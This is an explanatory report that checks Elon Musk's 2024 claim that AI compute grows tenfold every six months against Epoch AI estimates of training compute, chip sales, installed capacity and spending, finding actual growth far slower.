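# Elon Musk's 2024 claim that AI compute grows tenfold every six months

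## What did Musk say about AI compute in 2024, and where?

In early 2024 Elon Musk, who then ran Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, told several audiences that the computing power going into AI, known as "compute", was growing about tenfold every six months. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in a year. Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the supply of compute limits what developers can build. Fortune (2024) reported that in the same months Musk forecast AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

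The most quoted version comes from Bosch Connected World, a technology conference that Bosch held in Berlin at the end of February. New Atlas, in *Elon Musk*, quoted him as saying that the AI compute "coming online" appeared "to be increasing by a factor of 10 every six months". He made the claim, in one form or another, on at least three occasions between late February and early April, and apparently on a fourth in January. The wording changed from one talk to the next, so anyone citing the claim has to match the words to the occasion.

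| Date (2024) | Event | Wording | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on X Spaces, the live audio feature of Musk's social network X | A blog's paraphrase only | Weak. The date comes from Diamandis |
| 29 February | Bosch Connected World, Berlin, closing Q&A by video link | AI compute "coming online", up "by a factor of 10 every six months" | Good. Several outlets print nearly the same words |
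| 19 March | Abundance Summit, Los Angeles, by video link | "Dedicated AI compute", with "close to a 100x improvement per year" for the next few years | Fair. A recording exists, and an unsigned summary gives the same rate |
| 8 April | Interview with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, on X Spaces | At least tenfold a year, "if not every 6 to 9 months" | Good. Two press accounts agree closely, and a full recording exists |

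### Three quantities that go by the name of compute

Compute can mean either the number of operations per second that a set of chips can do or the total number of operations used on a task. The usual unit for the total is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

Musk never said exactly which quantity he meant, and there are three candidates. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Installed compute is the combined computing power of all AI chips in place at a given time. New compute is the computing power of the chips companies add in a given period, such as a quarter.

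Training compute and installed compute can grow at very different speeds. If a developer runs the same chips for 200 days instead of 100, the model's training compute doubles but installed compute doesn't change.

A claim of "tenfold every six months" could be true of new compute for a year or more and still be far too high for installed compute. Suppose the world starts with 100 units of installed compute, adds 10 units in one half-year and adds 100 in the next. New compute has grown tenfold, but installed compute has gone from 110 units to 210, which is less than double. If the additions kept growing at that pace, growth in the installed total would start to catch up. Another 1,000 units would bring the total to 1,210, nearly a sixfold rise, and 10,000 more would bring it to 11,210, a rise of more than ninefold.

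### What tenfold in six months amounts to

Growth claims often cover different periods, so comparing them requires converting them to a common measure. If a quantity grows by a factor of f every m months, it grows by a factor of f^(12/m) per year, because a year contains 12/m such periods. Its doubling time in months is m × ln 2 / ln f, where ln is the natural logarithm.

For Musk's figure, f is 10 and m is 6. The yearly factor is 10^(12/6), or 100, and the doubling time is 6 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about 1.8 months. His "100x" and his "factor of 10 every six months" are therefore the same claim.

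| Stated rate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every six months | 100x | 1.8 months | 10,000x |
| Tenfold every nine months | about 22x | 2.7 months | about 460x |
| Tenfold every year | 10x | 3.6 months | 100x |
| Doubling every six months | 4x | 6 months | 16x |

The exact wording matters because changing "six months" to "a year" cuts the implied growth over two years from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

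### The Bosch remark and its distortions

Musk almost certainly gave the Bosch talk on 29 February 2024, though the explicit date comes from an article published before the event. Teslarati's *How to Watch Elon Musk's Q&A at Bosch Connected World 2024* (2024) gave the conference dates as 28 and 29 February and relayed an announcement that Musk would join Bosch's Stefan Hartung and Markus Heyn on the 29th. Later reports are consistent with that date. IoT World Today's *Elon Musk on the Future of AI, Self-Driving Cars* describes a video Q&A that closed the conference, which suggests the second day, and Times News (2024), mirroring a Tech Times story, carried an account dated 1 March.

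The wording is also fairly well documented. New Atlas said it had lightly edited Musk's words, so its version may not be exact. IoT World Today printed the same sentence with some cuts, and also quoted remarks about self-driving cars that New Atlas left out, so it seems to have worked from the talk itself rather than from New Atlas's article. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're on the verge of the biggest technology revolution* also includes the sentence, but it credits New Atlas for part of its account, so it should not count as a third independent source. Its picture of Musk at the event comes from a YouTube video by Matthew Berman, which shows that footage was in circulation.

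Chips come online when they are switched on, so "compute coming online" most naturally means new compute, the amount that companies add in each period. Musk next described a "chip rush" bigger than any gold rush, which also suggests this reading because it is about how fast people were buying chips. He could have meant, more loosely, all the AI compute then online, and he may not have had the distinction in mind at all.

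In the next sentence, Musk said the rate "obviously" could not continue forever, "or it'll exceed the mass of the universe". If a thousand tonnes of chips grew a hundredfold a year, they would outweigh the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10^53 kilograms, in about 24 years, assuming that chips got no lighter for the computing power they deliver. He expected shortages of electrical transformers, and then of electricity, to hinder growth. He thought that in 2025 there would not be enough electricity to run all the chips.

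Some outlets changed the claim when they reported it. Bizcommunity, a business news site, quoted Musk as saying that computational power "seems to be doubling every six months". Doubling every six months is 4x per year, a twenty-fifth of the 100x per year that Musk's claim implies. It is also close to the 4–5x per year that the research group Epoch AI measured for training compute, so a reader who saw only this version would find nothing remarkable in it.

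It seems very unlikely that Bizcommunity has the right words and the others the wrong ones. Bizcommunity's *Musk says AI and EV revolution put earth on the verge*, the same article with its headline and opening, places the remark at the Bosch conference, so this is not a different talk. The article's other quotations are reworded in the same way. Musk's chip rush "bigger than any gold rush" became one that "dwarfs any gold rush in history", and his joke about needing transformers to run transformers now includes a "logistical ouroboros", a phrase missing from New Atlas's much longer extract. Somebody seems to have paraphrased the whole talk and presented the paraphrase as direct quotation.

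The Argentine newspaper El Cronista misreported the claim, writing that Musk estimated AI's demand for energy to be multiplying by ten every six months. Musk did say that electricity would run short, and the article seems to have combined the two points. But compute can grow faster than power use, because newer chips do more operations for each unit of electricity. Windows Central quoted Musk accurately but introduced the quotation by saying that the technology's "adoption and rapid growth" was increasing tenfold, and it is unclear what quantity that refers to.

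### How the wording shifted

If the blog paraphrased the January conversation accurately, Musk was already using the figure eight weeks before Berlin. Without his exact words, we can't tell which kind of compute he meant, and the January talk is a poorer source than the better-documented ones.

The March version is better attested, though still imperfectly. The Abundance Summit is an annual technology gathering that Diamandis curates. Singularity University's *2024 Abundance Summit* (2024), a list of videos from the event, dates the recording of Musk's session to 19 March. Diamandis also released the conversation as an episode of his podcast. Raydata's *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024), an unsigned summary of that episode, places the compute remark about six minutes in and gives the rate as tenfold every six months and as roughly a hundredfold a year.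 The summary is decent evidence for the number but poor evidence for the exact phrasing, for which the recording is the better source.

Musk's claim at the summit differed from his Berlin claim in two ways. First, it was about "dedicated AI compute", which sounds more like a stock (all the computing power installed for AI) than a flow. That makes the claim harder to satisfy, as the example with 100 units shows. Second, in Berlin he described how fast compute "appears to be" growing and added that this could not last, while at the summit he projected growth of close to a hundredfold a year for the next few years. Three years at that rate would be a millionfold increase. The two statements can be reconciled, because growth could continue for a few years and then slow, but the second is a much stronger claim and is hard to square with the electricity shortage he had forecast for 2025.

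By 8 April Musk had softened the claim. DailyAI quoted him as telling Nicolai Tangen, in a live interview on X Spaces, that "the computers dedicated to AI" were increasing at least tenfold every year, "if not every 6 to 9 months". Norges Bank Investment Management's *Elon Musk*, the fund's page for the interview, confirms the date and platform. technology24foryou (2024), a blog that copied an Ars Technica article, has almost the same words. The full conversation is also available as a podcast episode, In Good Company with Nicolai Tangen's *Elon Musk*, so this is one of the easier versions to check.

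The new wording gives a range, from "at least" tenfold a year up to the earlier rate of tenfold every six months, which is 100x a year. That makes it much easier to defend than the March statement, but also much less informative. DailyAI then restated it as "an order of magnitude every 9 months", or about 22x a year, which replaces Musk's range with a single value.

This version is also unclear about what was growing. "Computers dedicated to AI" suggests installed compute, but taken literally it could mean the number of machines, and the Ars Technica article described the computers as increasing "in capability". None of the three documented versions seems to be about training compute, the number of operations used to train a single model.

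### Where the number came from

None of the outlets that quoted Musk at length recorded a source, dataset or method for the figure, and his phrase "appears to be increasing" reads as an impression. He had made a similar remark in November 2023, when he told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak that AI was growing "in capability by perhaps five or tenfold per year", as Fortune (2023) reported. That was a slower rate and a different quantity, since capability has no agreed unit and need not rise in step with compute. Musk gave the period for tenfold growth first as a year, then as six months, and then as anything from six months to a year, which gives little reason to think he took the figure from data.

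Musk's claim still has some value as evidence, because he was a large buyer of AI chips and had reason to know how tight the market was. The concrete figures that DailyAI reported from the Tangen interview were about his own company, xAI. It was training its Grok 2 model on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the most sought-after for AI, and he expected Grok 3 to need 100,000. That fivefold increase, at a young company hurrying to catch up, may help explain why growth looked so fast to him, but one buyer's plans are weak evidence about compute worldwide.

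## How fast has the compute used to train AI models grown?

Training compute is the easiest to check of the three quantities Musk could have meant, because researchers have published estimates for hundreds of models. Many of those estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI updated its trend with data up to May 2024, the month after Musk's interview with Tangen, and concluded that training compute was growing 4–5x per year. That is slightly more than doubling every six months, compared with the tenfold rise Musk described.

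### How Epoch estimates training compute

Some developers publish the training compute of a model, and Epoch simply records it. For the rest Epoch has to work the number out, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, explains how. Where it can, Epoch counts operations from the model's design. For most language models the count comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

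Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

If a model's design is secret but its training hardware is known, Epoch estimates the compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI said it trained its 2020 model Image GPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip that can do 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each come to about 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

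When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI can estimate the model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is cruder, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known figures.

Epoch labels each compute estimate as accurate to within 3x, 10x or about 30x. Errors that large matter for a single model but affect a long trend much less. If Epoch had underestimated the compute of every model at the end of a 14-year series by a factor of ten, measured growth of 4.1x per year would really be about 4.8x.

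Epoch estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date, log10(C) = a + b × t, where C is training compute and t is time in years. The annual growth factor is 10^b, so a slope of 0.61 means compute grows about 4.1x per year. To estimate the margin of error, Epoch draws a random sample of models from its data, allowing repeats, and refits the line. It does this many times, and the middle 90% of the resulting growth factors form the 90% interval.

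### Why Epoch settled on 4–5x

The 2024 study included 333 estimates of training compute for "notable" models released since 2010, meaning models that were highly cited, set a record on a recognised test, were historically important or had many users. It also covered frontier models separately, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Growth in six months |
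|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x | 2.0x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5–11.8x | 2.1x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x | 2.3x |
| Frontier models | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x | 2.0x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x | 3.1x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x | 2.2x |
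| Musk's rate | | 100x | | 10x |

These are 90% intervals, though Epoch labels the one for the largest language models 90% in its text and 80% in its summary.

Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that early experiments used only a small part of the compute available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Past about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The size of the slowdown depends on two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch left out because most of their compute was used to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3x.

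Epoch recommended 4–5x per year as a summary figure because most of these ways of dividing the data gave a similar rate, and because it fits the growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4x per year from there would give 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, and 5x would give 8 × 10^25. Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra, which Google DeepMind released that month, took 5 × 10^25.

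The check is a bit easy to pass, since Epoch chose the growth rate after seeing the later models. With only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have had to choose a rate between 3x and 7x a year, and even 7x is far below Musk's rate.

### Fast growth from a low base

The results for language models are the most favourable to Musk. Their training compute grew 9.5x per year from June 2017, which is close to tenfold in a year, the bottom of the range he gave Tangen, but only about threefold in six months. This growth also seems to reflect language models catching up with other AI systems. They started small, and after the largest of them matched the largest AI systems of any kind around 2020, growth in the compute used to train the largest language models slowed to about 5x per year, though Epoch thought the evidence could also fit growth of up to 7x per year.

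Growth estimates are least certain for the period closest to Musk's remarks. For notable models released after February 2022, the interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x per year, wide enough to be consistent with either a sharp slowdown or an acceleration. Even the upper end is roughly tenfold a year, which is slower than the tenfold every six months that Musk claimed.

Some estimates are higher but weakly supported. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9x per year, with an interval reaching 62.6x, but that trend rests on five models. One of Epoch's alternative fits, which allows a sudden break in the trend for language models in November 2022, gives 71x per year afterwards. Its interval, from about 4x to almost 10,000x, is too wide to be very informative, and Epoch preferred the simple straight-line fit.

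Musk's own company did grow at about the pace he described, at least for a while. Epoch AI has since published a model-by-model list with these estimates for xAI:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 2.9 × 10^24 | |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 10x in 9 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 12x in 6 months |
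| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4x in 5 months |

Two tenfold jumps, one in nine months and one in six, fit "every 6 to 9 months" well, which gives some support to the idea that Musk was generalising from xAI's plans. Grok-1 had used about a seventeenth of Gemini Ultra's compute. Once xAI had the largest known training run, growth in its training compute slowed sharply.

Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could scale up the compute for new post-training methods tenfold every four months, which is faster than Musk's rate. But the main run had typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Epoch expected growth at that pace to last not much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the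 compute budget.

### OpenAI's faster trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is growth of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5x, per year. The commentary on its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, rounds this to tenfold per year.

The chart shows a 300,000-fold increase in about five years, from AlexNet, an image-recognition model, in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. At Musk's rate, the same increase would take less than three years. The chart is the best-known evidence cited for rapid growth in training compute, and it covers a period when researchers were moving from one or two chips to hundreds. Even so, the yearly growth it shows is only about a ninth of what Musk described.

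AlphaGo Zero is a doubtful endpoint. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch's newer list gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10^20. The gap is probably due to whether one counts the simulated games. The fast trend doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero, though. By OpenAI's figures, Google's 2016 translation model used over 13,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is also growth of about 11x per year.

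The pace OpenAI found didn't last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 milestone systems, compared with the 15 behind OpenAI's trend, and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. It also described an earlier analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who argued that growth had stalled after 2018, noting that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

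Sevilla and colleagues thought both earlier results came from small samples and from fitting a single trend where there were two. Around late 2015, large companies began training models far bigger than everyone else's. A single trend line looks very steep if it spans that jump and flat if it starts afterward. When the large models were treated separately, their training compute doubled about every ten months, or grew 2.3x per year, though Sevilla and colleagues said this slower rate might be noise because there were only 16 such models. Epoch's 2024 definition of the frontier gives a faster trend, so the exact rate depends on which models count as large.

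### What Musk's rate would have required by the end of 2025

Gemini Ultra is a convenient starting point because it was the largest model with a public compute estimate, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, when Musk spoke. Applying each growth rate to that estimate gives the expected size of the largest training run at later dates.

| Growth rate | July 2025 (19 months) | December 2025 (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x per year | 4.5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
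| 5x per year | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 100x per year | 7 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^29 |

The largest training run that Epoch has estimated since then is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and its compute falls between the projections for that month at 4x and 5x growth per year. It is about 150 times smaller than Musk's rate would imply. The tenfold increase from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4 took 19 months.

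Both estimates in this comparison are uncertain. Epoch AI rates its Gemini Ultra figure as low-precision, and it based its Grok 4 estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch called "often vague". A threefold error in either estimate would noticeably change the measured growth rate but would do little to close a gap of 150x.

A bigger problem is that developers have disclosed little since early 2025. Epoch has no numerical estimate for OpenAI's o3 or GPT-4.1, or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its model-by-model list ends in September 2025. A developer may well have trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 without publishing the details. But it could hardly have used 1,000 times as much, as Musk's rate required by December 2025. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (hours of work by one H100 chip). A thousand times that would require about 100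 million H100s running for 100 days, and the largest data centre known in November 2026 had the equivalent of 1.5 million.

The limited evidence from 2025 suggests that some developers were holding back on training compute. Epoch judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. At Musk's rate, training runs would have passed 10^27 FLOP in the summer of 2024. More than a year later, the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still asking forecasters, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would reach that level before June 2027.

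Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate has barely changed in the meantime. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020 (90% interval: 4–6x), doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch AI's latest fit to its model-by-model data gives growth of 4.7x per year since 2010.

The most recent part of that trend is less certain. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. Growth of 5x per year would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may have fallen behind the trend, but more likely they had stopped publishing enough for outsiders to tell whether they had kept up.

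### One model is not the whole field

Musk was talking about compute across the whole field, whereas Epoch's trend counts only the operations used to train individual models. OpenAI also measured compute per model in 2018, because it considered this the best guide to how powerful the best models would be. It noted that this measure differs greatly from the total amount of compute in use.

Training runs use only part of that total. Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and roughly $5 billion for research and training compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs. Across the industry, Epoch AI judged that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

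The field's total compute can therefore grow at a different pace from the compute used to train its biggest models. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that data-centre construction had continued while training runs grew more slowly. But Musk's rate, which equals 100x per year, is far too high for new compute as well. Epoch found that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024.

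## How fast has the world's total AI computing power grown?

Both growth rates come from Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales. Sales are the closest available test of Musk's Berlin claim because he was talking about the compute "coming online" across the whole field.

### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number for its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, by combining the revenue that companies report with chip prices and volumes from analysts and the press. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023 at roughly $25,000 each, for a total of $10.6 billion.

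A simple count of chips would be misleading, because newer models are much faster than older ones. Epoch therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means 8-bit operations per second. AI companies now widely use this low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3, so a million of them add about 2.3 million to the total.

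Most of Epoch's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch also counts chips when companies deliver them rather than when customers switch them on. If chips always took three months to install, the whole curve would move three months later, but the growth rate would stay the same.

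### New compute grew fastest in 2023

Epoch's data from before 2024 cover only Nvidia and Google, so the table adds up Epoch's January 2026 estimates for those two companies. The last column compares each quarter with the one six months earlier, the period Musk used.

| Quarter | New compute (H100-equivalents) | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | |
| Q1 2023 | 117,000 | |
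| Q2 2023 | 245,000 | 2.7x |
| Q3 2023 | 394,000 | 3.4x |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 2.2x |
| Q1 2024 | 693,000 | 1.8x |
| Q2 2024 | 824,000 | 1.5x |
| Q3 2024 | 1,015,000 | 1.5x |
| Q4 2024 | 1,521,000 | 1.8x |

New compute grew about 6x between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, when Musk gave his Berlin talk. Epoch AI attributes the surge, led by Nvidia's new H100, to demand that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is the best case for Musk's claim, but steady growth of 6x per year is only about 2.4x in six months. The fastest growth over any half-year in the table was 3.4x. If Epoch had overestimated the quarter at the start of that half-year by a factor of 1.5 and underestimated the quarter at the end by the same factor, the true figure would be 7.6x, still short of ten. The surge was already fading by the time Musk spoke, and growth over the latest half-year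 had been only 1.8x.

Sales of the H100 grew at something like the pace Musk described. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 of them in the third quarter of 2022 and 57,000 two quarters later, a ninefold rise in six months. Over the following year, quarterly sales rose almost tenfold again, to about 550,000. But sales of a new product start from zero, and the H100 was partly replacing the A100, whose quarterly sales fell from 113,000 to 15,000 over the course of 2023. Someone who followed only the H100 could easily have overestimated how fast total AI computing power was growing.

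In January 2026, Epoch estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x per year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7–4.1x). Epoch described this as growth in total capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the figure measures growth in new compute. It is also probably a little too high, because the data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024. They accounted for about 25% of new compute that quarter, so adding them looks like growth. Epoch thinks the effect is minimal.

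Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), separate the 2023 surge from the growth since 2024, which they put at about 2.5x per year, or 1.6x in six months. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since then, but they aren't statistically significant, and Epoch notes that they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

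Parts of the market can still grow much faster than the whole. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If Broadcom could sustain that pace, its shipments would grow 16x per year, which is less than a sixth of Musk's rate.

### Installed compute has grown about threefold a year

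Installed compute is a harder test for Musk, because new chips join a stock that already exists. Ignoring chips that wear out, the growth factor over a year is:

1 + (compute added during the year ÷ compute installed at the start)

For installed compute to grow a hundredfold in a year, companies would have to add 99 times the computing power of all the AI chips already in place.

Total AI computing power grew far more slowly than tenfold every six months in 2023. An older Epoch AI study estimated installed Nvidia compute from the company's data-centre revenue and the mix of chips in known clusters, then subtracted chips that had probably failed. Its figures imply growth of only about 1.7x during 2023, even though new compute was growing several times faster, because a large stock of older chips was still in use. That may be too low, since newer sales data suggest that Nvidia sold fewer A100s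 in 2022 than the study assumed. Counting only chips sold since the start of 2022 gives an upper limit of 5.6x, with the combined Nvidia and Google total rising from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to 1.6 million during 2023. The true figure is probably between 1.7x and 5.6x.

The world's total AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of that year. Perhaps 16 million of those were running by then if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

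At the Abundance Summit, Musk projected "close to a 100x improvement per year." At that rate, the 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 would have grown to 16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual total was 20 million, about 800 times smaller. Actual growth over those two years was even lower than the 13-fold increase between the recorded totals, because the 2023 figure leaves out older chips and several manufacturers.

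H100-equivalents may understate the improvement, since they compare only peak speeds on paper. How well a chip runs a finished model also depends on its memory and on how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), tried to account for this. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity by the ordinary measure grew 2.6x. The choice of measure can nearly double the annual growth figure, but Musk's claim implies growth of 100x a year, about 40 times the ordinary figure.

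### The biggest sites and the fastest-growing companies

Musk might have been thinking of the leading edge of the industry, where compute could plausibly grow faster than it does worldwide. There are several ways to test this.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3x | 1.8x |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x |
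| OpenAI's compute | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1x | 2.0x |
| Anthropic's compute | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 5–6x | 2.3–2.5x |
| xAI's largest cluster | April to September 2024 | | about 7x |
| xAI's main data centres | September 2024 to end of 2025 | 3.6x | 1.9x |

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's series starts in August 2024 with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026 the record holder was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000, a nearly tenfold increase in 21 months. The trend is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch randomly varied their sizes and dates to allow for errors, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3x and 5.1x per year. Epoch also expected a pause after xAI's Colossus 2 took the record, with no meaningfully larger site before the second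 half of 2027.

Over a longer period, the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew even more slowly, at 2.5x per year. This figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on public data about more than 500 systems.

OpenAI's growth is unusually well documented because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks these estimates against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The two methods agree closely for 2025 but less well for 2024, when the spending figures imply about 500,000. If that is right, OpenAI's compute grew faster in 2024 and more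 slowly in 2025 than the power figures imply, but its total growth over the two years is almost the same.

Anthropic's computing power grew faster, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to between 1.1 and 1.3 million a year later. Anthropic's 2025 figure is less reliable than OpenAI's because it depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity.

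### Was Musk generalising from xAI?

xAI came closest to the rate Musk described. In April 2024 he said it was training Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s. By early September its new Colossus data centre in Memphis held 100,000, a fivefold increase in about five months. If xAI had continued at that pace, it would have grown about 7x every six months. The comparison is a bit loose, since 20,000 was the number of chips training one model and xAI may have had others.

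Growth then slowed. Colossus took until February 2025 to double to 200,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's two Memphis sites together had about 550,000 at the end of that year. If Colossus had grown tenfold every six months from its 100,000 in September 2024, it would have reached about 46 million by then, more than twice the computing power of all the AI chips ever sold.

Musk's plans for xAI are therefore a plausible source for the figure, but he may also have been thinking of projects announced by companies and governments, such as the cluster in Kuwait that he mentioned in January. A list of announced projects can grow much faster than the supply of chips, because announcing a data centre takes far less time than building one. The announcements from a few busy months could well suggest tenfold growth, but some of those chips would not arrive for years, and Epoch notes that planned data centres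 are more likely to be late than early. Both explanations are inferences about what he had in mind.

### What hundredfold growth would cost

According to Epoch, the computing power that a dollar of chips buys has historically grown by about 30% a year. For new compute to grow 100x in a year, spending would therefore have to grow about 77x (100 ÷ 1.3).

Epoch's price estimates put the cost of the Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2023 at about $32 billion. At Musk's rate, the bill would have been:

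| Year | Spending on chips at Musk's rate |
|---|---|
| 2023 (actual) | $32 billion |
| 2024 | $2.5 trillion |
| 2025 | $190 trillion |

The 2025 figure is well above the world economy's annual output of a little over $100 trillion. Actual spending on the two companies' chips reached about $94 billion in 2024, nearly three times the 2023 total.

Even if prices fell faster, so that a dollar bought twice as much computing power every year, spending would still have to grow 50-fold a year for the claim to be true. If Musk meant installed compute, the first year would have cost even more, because multiplying the stock by 100 would have taken at least 120 times as much new compute in 2024 as in 2023.

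Buyers' spending has grown much more slowly than tenfold every six months. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Its *Data Insights* puts growth in compute spending at 3x per year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

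### The joke about the mass of the universe

Musk joked that at his rate, the mass of chips would soon exceed that of the universe. This would be true even if chips got lighter. Growing 100x per year, a thousand tonnes of chips would reach the mass of the universe in 24 years. Halving the chips' weight per unit of computing power every two years would add only about two years.

But any steady exponential growth in chips would eventually make them outweigh the universe, so the joke is little help in judging whether Musk had the rate right. At the 2.5x per year that Epoch has measured since 2024, the same chips would take about 118 years to do so, assuming the weight of each chip didn't change.

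## Does the growth of compute support Musk's forecasts of AI smarter than humans?

In March 2024, in the same weeks as his claims about compute, Musk posted on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. He was replying to a clip of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to match any person by 2029.

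On 8 April, Musk told Tangen that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (The Irish Times, 2024, from the Financial Times). A Reuters story on the same interview, published by BusinessLIVE as *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024), quotes a looser forecast. In it, he expects AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years", which could mean as late as April 2026. A year earlier, he had given 2029 as the date for full artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of tasks.

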